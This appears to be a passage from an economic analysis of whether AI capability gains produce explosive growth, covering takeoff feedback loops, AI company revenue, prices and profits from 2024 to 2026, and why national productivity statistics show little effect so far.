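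Today, if a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles, and each further machine adds less. If AI can fully replace labour, the economy can use its output to add "workers" too. Doubling both inputs would double output with the same technology, but the extra research also improves technology, so output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that standard growth models then generally predict ever faster growth, a result they credit to an earlier review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this requires each dollar spent on running AI to ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

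Epoch AI built this mechanism into a simulation called *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for them. This raises output, part of which goes back into AI. Users can set how strongly tasks depend on each other and how much computing power full automation requires.

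*GATE* also includes constraints that slow growth. Building chip factories and data centres too quickly raises costs, and users can add an input in fixed supply, such as land. But the model leaves out shortages of training data and the appearance of new tasks for people. It also assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, which Jones and Tonetti leave open. Any explosive growth it simulates follows from that assumption, so it can't be evidence that the assumption is true.

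Even an economy without human workers would need energy and materials. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may also adapt slowly. Such limits would eventually end explosive growth, but growth wouldn't necessarily stay near 2% before then.

### Reorganisation and the J-curve

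Firms may also take years to benefit from tasks that AI can already do. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics. Productivity grew slowly for the first 25 years after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, then much faster for a decade from 1915. Firms had to redesign production around the new machines and train people to use them. Baily and colleagues report similar obstacles to AI adoption, including regulation, skill shortages and high costs.

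The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that statistics make this delay look worse than it is. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year, then takes ten people off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10% because the statistics include the ten people's time but not the better process they are building. When the process is ready and output rises to 115, the whole rise counts as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling before it rises.

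Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that statistics missed AI investment worth 0.55% of output in 2017. They used stock-market values, which reflect investors' hopes as well as what firms have built. A J-curve also can't be recognised from its initial dip, because measured productivity dips in the same way when a firm's redesign fails, but then never climbs. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with large later gains but aren't evidence that those gains will come.

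### Revenue as an input to takeoff

Economic returns can also help cause a takeoff. An AI company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and data, and uses them to train an even better one. This loop can work even if AI contributes nothing to research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines it with the research feedback loop. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation where AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough.

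Korinek, a co-author of that paper, also led the work on the three scenarios, in which AI's effect on research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. The model behind these scenarios ties research spending to GDP, omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and leaves physical research tasks as a bottleneck. The contrast with the paper's results shows how much the assumed feedback loops matter. Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios' estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

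Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Let y be the proportional rise in an AI company's revenue for each ECI point. Their earlier calibration gave the research loop a strength of 0.56 and implied that training compute adds 6.5 ECI points per unit of its natural logarithm. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending and data is left out, the condition becomes

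0.56 + 6.5y + 4.3y > 1, or y > 0.04

The second term is revenue spent on training compute, and the third is revenue spent on research compute. Together, the loops would sustain an acceleration if each ECI point raised revenue by about 4% and compute spending rose in proportion.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The best models have gained 14 to 19 ECI points a year, so revenue has grown 6% to 8% per point, which is above the threshold. But revenue also grows because customers adopt models that already exist. If better models caused only half of the growth, y would be 3% to 4%, just below the threshold. This calculation shows that revenue could make the loop self-sustaining when the research loop alone is too weak, but nobody has measured y well enough to establish that it does.

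The loop can't rely on one industry's revenue forever. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. Five more triplings would bring it to about $24 trillion, most of the current output of the United States. Well before then, further growth would require AI to enlarge the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on how much GDP responds to capability, and expect the larger economic loops to be slower. If capabilities grow only in narrow areas such as AI research, this loop will contribute little.

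For now, investors pay for most of what AI companies spend, so the loop depends more on expected returns than on current ones. Investors who expect the capability trend to continue pay for the computing power that helps sustain it. If they lost confidence, funding could shrink while revenue was still rising, and progress might slow even though the models had met technical expectations.

### The share of work that still needs people

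The most useful evidence for choosing between cautious and optimistic models is the cost-weighted share of paid work that still needs people, and how fast that share is falling. It reflects both what AI can do and what firms let it do, which benchmark scores can't measure. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the rate of decline determines whether the acceleration is slow or fast.

Researchers can check the three scenarios' predictions for AI's share of labour's work fairly soon. The curves that Korinek and colleagues use imply that this share will rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 3%, 5% or 12% by mid-2028, and 4%, 12% or 30% by the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does nine tenths of its share without a person, so the work left for people would shrink by 8% to 9% a year from mid-2026, about twice the initial rate in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version.

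Current measurements are too rough to track this precisely. The estimate of affected tasks is based on how people use one company's AI, Claude, and the estimate of adoption is based on surveys that ask firms whether they use AI at all. Better data would show how fast automation is spreading, but not whether it will ever be complete, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower version, economies that eventually automate everything and economies that never do grow almost identically for 75 years.

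## Revenue, prices and productivity data

If capability curves predict economic results, the accounts of AI companies, their customers and whole countries should show some sign of it by now. Benchmark scores have risen steadily since 2024. AI companies' revenue has also risen, though at a very uneven rate. Their profits and national productivity have hardly increased.

### Revenue since 2024

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which extends recent sales to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Its ordinary accounts show revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year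 at that rate.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annualised rate, about eightfold in early 2026. Todd leaves out Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. In Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) found nearly the same rates for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The two companies' annualised revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

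Growth has slowed during 2026. The last row of the table adds Anthropic's $81 billion to about $50 billion for OpenAI.

| Period in 2026 | Combined annualised revenue | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11-fold |
| April to July | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7-fold |
| August to October | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4-fold |

You and Bye warn against taking such short-term rates literally, because the dates and amounts come from scattered reports. If the $105 billion figure is for late August, the last rate would be about 3.4-fold and the one before it about 4.7-fold, a much milder slowdown.

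The earlier acceleration may also have been less remarkable than it looks, because combined revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, since each company first reported $1 billion in annualised revenue. If a company with $1 billion in revenue grew tenfold a year and one with $9 billion grew 3.4-fold, their combined revenue would grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 5-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company would make up more of the total each year. Todd therefore asked in spring whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it had caught up with OpenAI. Its quarterly growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

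Accounting differences add to the apparent acceleration in revenue. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic can therefore raise combined revenue without spending more.

### Revenue per ECI point

Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in capability gives a rough measure of how closely the two are linked:

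revenue growth per point ≈ ln(yearly revenue growth) / ECI points gained per year

If scores rose at Epoch AI's average of 14 points a year, the 3.2-fold revenue growth of 2024 works out to ln(3.2) / 14, or about 8% more revenue per point. But scores probably rose more slowly in early 2024, and they have risen by about 19 points a year since August 2025, so the last column of the table uses a rough guess of the pace in each period.

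| Period | Yearly revenue growth | Per point, at 14 points a year | Per point, at a varying pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2-fold | 8% | 10% (12 points) |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold | 11% | 10% (15 points) |
| Early 2026 | 8-fold | 15% | 11% (19 points) |
| August to October 2026 | 2.4-fold | 6% | 5% (19 points) |

Assuming a constant pace, revenue growth per point nearly doubles and then falls by more than half. With the guessed paces, it stays close to 10% for more than two years before halving. The link is positive in every period, but it isn't stable enough to forecast revenue a year ahead. Extending the early-2026 rate from March's $55 billion would have given a forecast of about $185 billion by the end of October. The slower 2025 rate would have given $136 billion, close to the actual $131 billion, but in March there was no good reason to prefer it.

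A close fit would not have shown that capability causes revenue, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years are strongly correlated. The ECI would correlate just as well with the logarithm of the number of AI chips in use. Analysts usually address this by testing whether revenue grew faster than usual when scores did. With only four periods and guessed growth rates, that test has almost no statistical power.

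Causation also runs from revenue to capability scores, since revenue pays for computing power. Investment can raise both at once by funding larger training runs and more sales staff.

AI revenue seems to grow in bursts, judging by You and Bye's history of the industry. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised the company's annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold a year. They suggest that the 2026 burst began when coding agents became good enough for much more work, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the value of the next point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends on whether it makes models good enough for another large kind of work, which can't be predicted from the average value of past points.

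Some of the growth comes from the spread of existing models. According to Anthropic's accounts, its quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold in the year to September, and so did the number of customers paying at least $100,000, from about 950 to 11,900, so revenue per large customer hardly changed. This suggests that AI spread to more firms, although some of the new large customers were probably small customers who began to use much more of it.

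### Comparing models, companies and sectors

Comparisons at a single date are better evidence because industry-wide growth affects every model and company being compared, but the results of these comparisons are mixed.

Willison (2026) cites July billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's payment cards. Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 8%, though it completed almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. The older Opus 4.6 still accounted for 7%. Willison attributes Fable 5's small share to its cost. Many customers evidently preferred a cheaper model that was good enough. Because each task costs more with Fable 5, its share of the work was probably even smaller than its share of the spending.

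A new model can still win customers quickly. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and accounted for 3.5% of the month's spending in its first eight days. If total spending was even through the month, its share over those eight days was about 14%.

Revenue at individual companies has not always followed ECI scores. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's best model on the ECI, about five points above OpenAI's previous best. At 8% to 15% per point, that gain should bring in 50% to 110% more revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Customers had not increased their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating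 after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the stall to the new model's reception. Anthropic's annualised revenue, by contrast, rose about 14% in October alone, before the release of Fable 5.2.

GPT-6.2 had been out for only about two weeks by the end of November, so it's too early to say that its higher score brought no revenue. But a company's sales also depend on how far it leads its rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic both gain five points, neither gives customers a new reason to switch. Rising scores can benefit the industry as a whole even if a company that only keeps pace with its rivals gains little.

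Differences between sectors fit the capability data better. Baily and colleagues report that AI use is especially high in the information sector, which employs many programmers. In May 2026, 31% of the sector's job advertisements mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. Benchmark scores have also risen fastest in programming. However, software firms tend to adopt any digital tool early, and some of these advertisements come from companies that build AI. A stronger test would be whether law firms' spending on AI rises faster than accountants' after models improve specifically at legal work.

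### Cheaper answers and dearer models

AI revenue is the price of AI multiplied by the amount sold, and the price has fallen while the amount sold has risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Earlier estimates were as high as 1,000-fold, partly because they used the price per token and ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models need.

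Prices fell fastest for the most capable models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms, and the rest to better chips and stronger competition.

Yet the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a test and costs $100 to run on it. A year later, a new model might score 60% for $10, while the best model scores 80% for $300. The cost of scoring 60% would have fallen tenfold, while the cost of running the best model would have tripled.

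The second price matters for extrapolation because a curve of record scores shows what AI can do at any cost. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast as record scores, though the difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming. An AI company may be willing to pay $300 for an answer that improves its next model, but an insurer that handles millions of claims probably can't pay that much for each one, so the record curve is a better guide to AI research than to ordinary business. Baily and colleagues also point out that productivity rises only when people get more done for the same cost.

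More recent estimates of the fall in price are larger. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that prices fall 13-fold a year. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a working paper for the Bank of Canada, estimates about 16-fold, because a 35-fold fall in the price per token, for models of equal performance, is partly offset by a 2.2-fold yearly increase in the length of answers. All these estimates use benchmark scores to decide which models are equally good, so flaws in the benchmarks carry over to the estimates.

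Cheaper AI can raise or lower revenue. If the price falls tenfold and customers buy five times as much, revenue halves. Combined revenue rose 4.7-fold in 2025, so if prices fell tenfold, customers bought about 47 times as much AI of a given quality. Demand drove up the price of computing power in early 2026. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips, which normally falls about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months.

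Competition has since made it harder for the companies to turn better models into higher prices. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut prices on two recent models after corporate customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) finds from Anthropic's accounts that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. But usage might have been lower at those prices, so the cuts may have reduced revenue by less than $600 million.

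### What users gain

Revenue also differs from what AI is worth to its users. Someone who would pay up to $100 a month for a $20 subscription gains $80 a month in what economists call consumer surplus, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. If a competitor forces the price down to $10, revenue from that user halves and their surplus rises to $90, though the AI is as useful as before. People who use a free version also benefit but bring in no subscription revenue.

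Korinek and McKelvey think users' gains from AI probably exceed AI revenue by a wide margin, as with many other digital services. They draw on research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who measure the value of free goods that national accounts leave out. A slowdown in revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI has become less useful to people. But an AI company can't repay its lenders with gains that go to its users, so those gains can't support a forecast of high revenue or profit.

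Business customers may also get less value from AI than they pay for it. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game and companies rarely keep paying for something useless. That argument is good over several years, but in a single year a firm may buy AI because it expects a benefit later, because its competitors are buying it, or because a manager has set a target for its use. In those cases, revenue reflects the benefits buyers hope for as much as those they have received.

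### Profit and the money already committed

The two largest AI companies have similar models but very different profits. The table uses each company's own adjusted figures, which leave out some costs, such as Anthropic's stock-based pay.

| | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
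| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents helped raise OpenAI's revenue by almost half in the third quarter. The company still spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. Anthropic returned to an unadjusted operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing power bought at short notice. It also took $2 billion in charges for an employee donation programme.

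Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is a poor measure of how its business is doing. About $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar contracts, which produce paper losses as the company's own value rises. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. A capable model can evidently support a profitable business, but OpenAI's accounts show that having such a model doesn't guarantee a profit.

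Future revenue also has to cover spending the companies have already promised. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue in October. If revenue kept growing 14% a month, it would pass that level in early 2027. If revenue stalled, as OpenAI's has, Anthropic's sales would not cover these commitments even if it had no other costs.

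Much of the industry's expansion relies on borrowed money. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. It also reported that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If $300 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, its owners must earn $60 billion a year from it to recover the cost, before paying for interest, electricity or staff.

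Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, which spends some of that money on their cloud services. Ehsan notes that this makes it difficult to know how much of the demand would exist without the investments. Landymore reports that OpenAI was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI had concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on computing power. That now looks less certain for OpenAI.

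Anthropic's high valuation isn't independent evidence that ordinary business customers will generate large returns. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors without it. Investors who accept that plan are partly betting on faster AI research. If they value the company highly because they believe the forecasts of takeoff, their optimism can't confirm those forecasts.

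### Firms, workers and national accounts

Most firms that buy AI report little change so far. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and about nine in ten said AI had had no effect over the previous three years. Most of that period came before the coding agents of late 2025, so the survey mostly reflects older models.

Many workers use AI only occasionally, which hardly changes what a firm produces. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which half of US workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. In a Pew survey from September 2025, 21% of workers used it for at least some of their work.

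The executives' answers are compatible with a small average gain. Korinek and colleagues' estimates of AI use imply that AI had raised US productivity by 0.3% to 0.4% by mid-2026. If one firm in ten had gained 3.5% and the others nothing, the average across firms of equal size would be 0.35%. Executives also can't see how their firms would have done without AI, and might easily miss a gain of 1% in a year when sales, prices and staff all changed.

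National statistics are no more informative. Korinek and McKelvey wrote in May 2026 that GDP growth in the United States and other rich economies had stayed moderate, and that productivity statistics had "barely ticked up". AI revenue is still small relative to national output. The $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August was about a thousandth of the world economy.

Much of AI companies' revenue doesn't add to GDP directly. GDP counts final products and subtracts what firms buy from each other to avoid counting it twice. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and does the same work for the same fees, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the law firm's falls by the same amount. GDP grows only if the law firm does more or better work, or its lawyers produce something else in the time they save. AI revenue can therefore rise tenfold before productivity changes noticeably.

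### What the statistics may miss

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI is also hard to measure in national accounts, because AI spending is scattered across categories such as cloud computing and professional services, and statistical agencies rarely adjust for quality improvements as large as AI's. They made a separate estimate for the United States, using data centres' electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips ran and valuing those hours at rental prices. This gave $37 billion of AI computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

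They then adjusted for quality, assuming that companies used half their computing power to answer users and half for research and training. Spending on answering users grew about 2.4-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much output of a given quality as the year before, so quality-adjusted output to users grew about 39-fold a year. Including training, total AI production grew more than 20-fold a year.

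If all this improvement had passed straight into final products, real GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound, and don't claim that the error in today's GDP is large enough to matter much. Their caution is reasonable, because if AI helps a manufacturer make more cars, the accounts already count the cars. And if a dollar buys 160 answers instead of ten, the user isn't 16 times better off, because the last hundred questions are probably much less important than the first ten.

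Evidence from earlier technologies also supports a modest estimate. Economists who looked for unmeasured growth from the internet and semiconductors found measurement errors, but these were too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because it may replace human labour, whereas earlier technologies needed people to use them. That possibility is a reason to improve the statistics, but it isn't evidence of a large effect in the past.

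Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by companies, mainly Nvidia, that design chips and have others manufacture them. The missing value comes from selling equipment to build AI, so it is evidence of an investment boom, not of firms becoming more productive by using AI.

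### Delay, mismeasurement and small effects

A small true effect is enough to explain the national figures. Spread over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026, a gain of 0.3% to 0.4% is about 0.1 percentage points a year. Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons. To distinguish a steady effect of size e from zero with reasonable confidence, an economist needs roughly

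years of data = (2 / e)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take 400 years of data, so national productivity figures can't show whether AI has had the effect its current use implies or no effect.

Mismeasurement probably accounts for less. Even if GDP leaves out large gains to consumers, the executives' answers concern their own firms and don't depend on how statisticians adjust prices. For business productivity to have risen a lot, the increase would have to be missing from the national accounts and unnoticed by most of the people running the businesses.

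Delayed adoption may explain why the effect of AI is still small when models can do so much. The low share of daily users and the rapid growth in Anthropic's large customers both support this explanation. But it is a reason to expect larger gains later only if firms that have used AI heavily for some time gain much more than others. The studies of programmers give some reason for doubt, since software firms adopted AI early and their large gains in code led to much smaller gains in finished products. If that pattern holds elsewhere, wider adoption will help less than the capability curve suggests.

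Faster growth would be easier to detect. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues for 2030, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which would take about six years to show up clearly under the same assumption. In their extreme scenario, it adds nearly four points, which would show up within a year or so. Two more years of ordinary productivity figures would therefore be strong evidence against the extreme scenario, but could not rule out the middle one.
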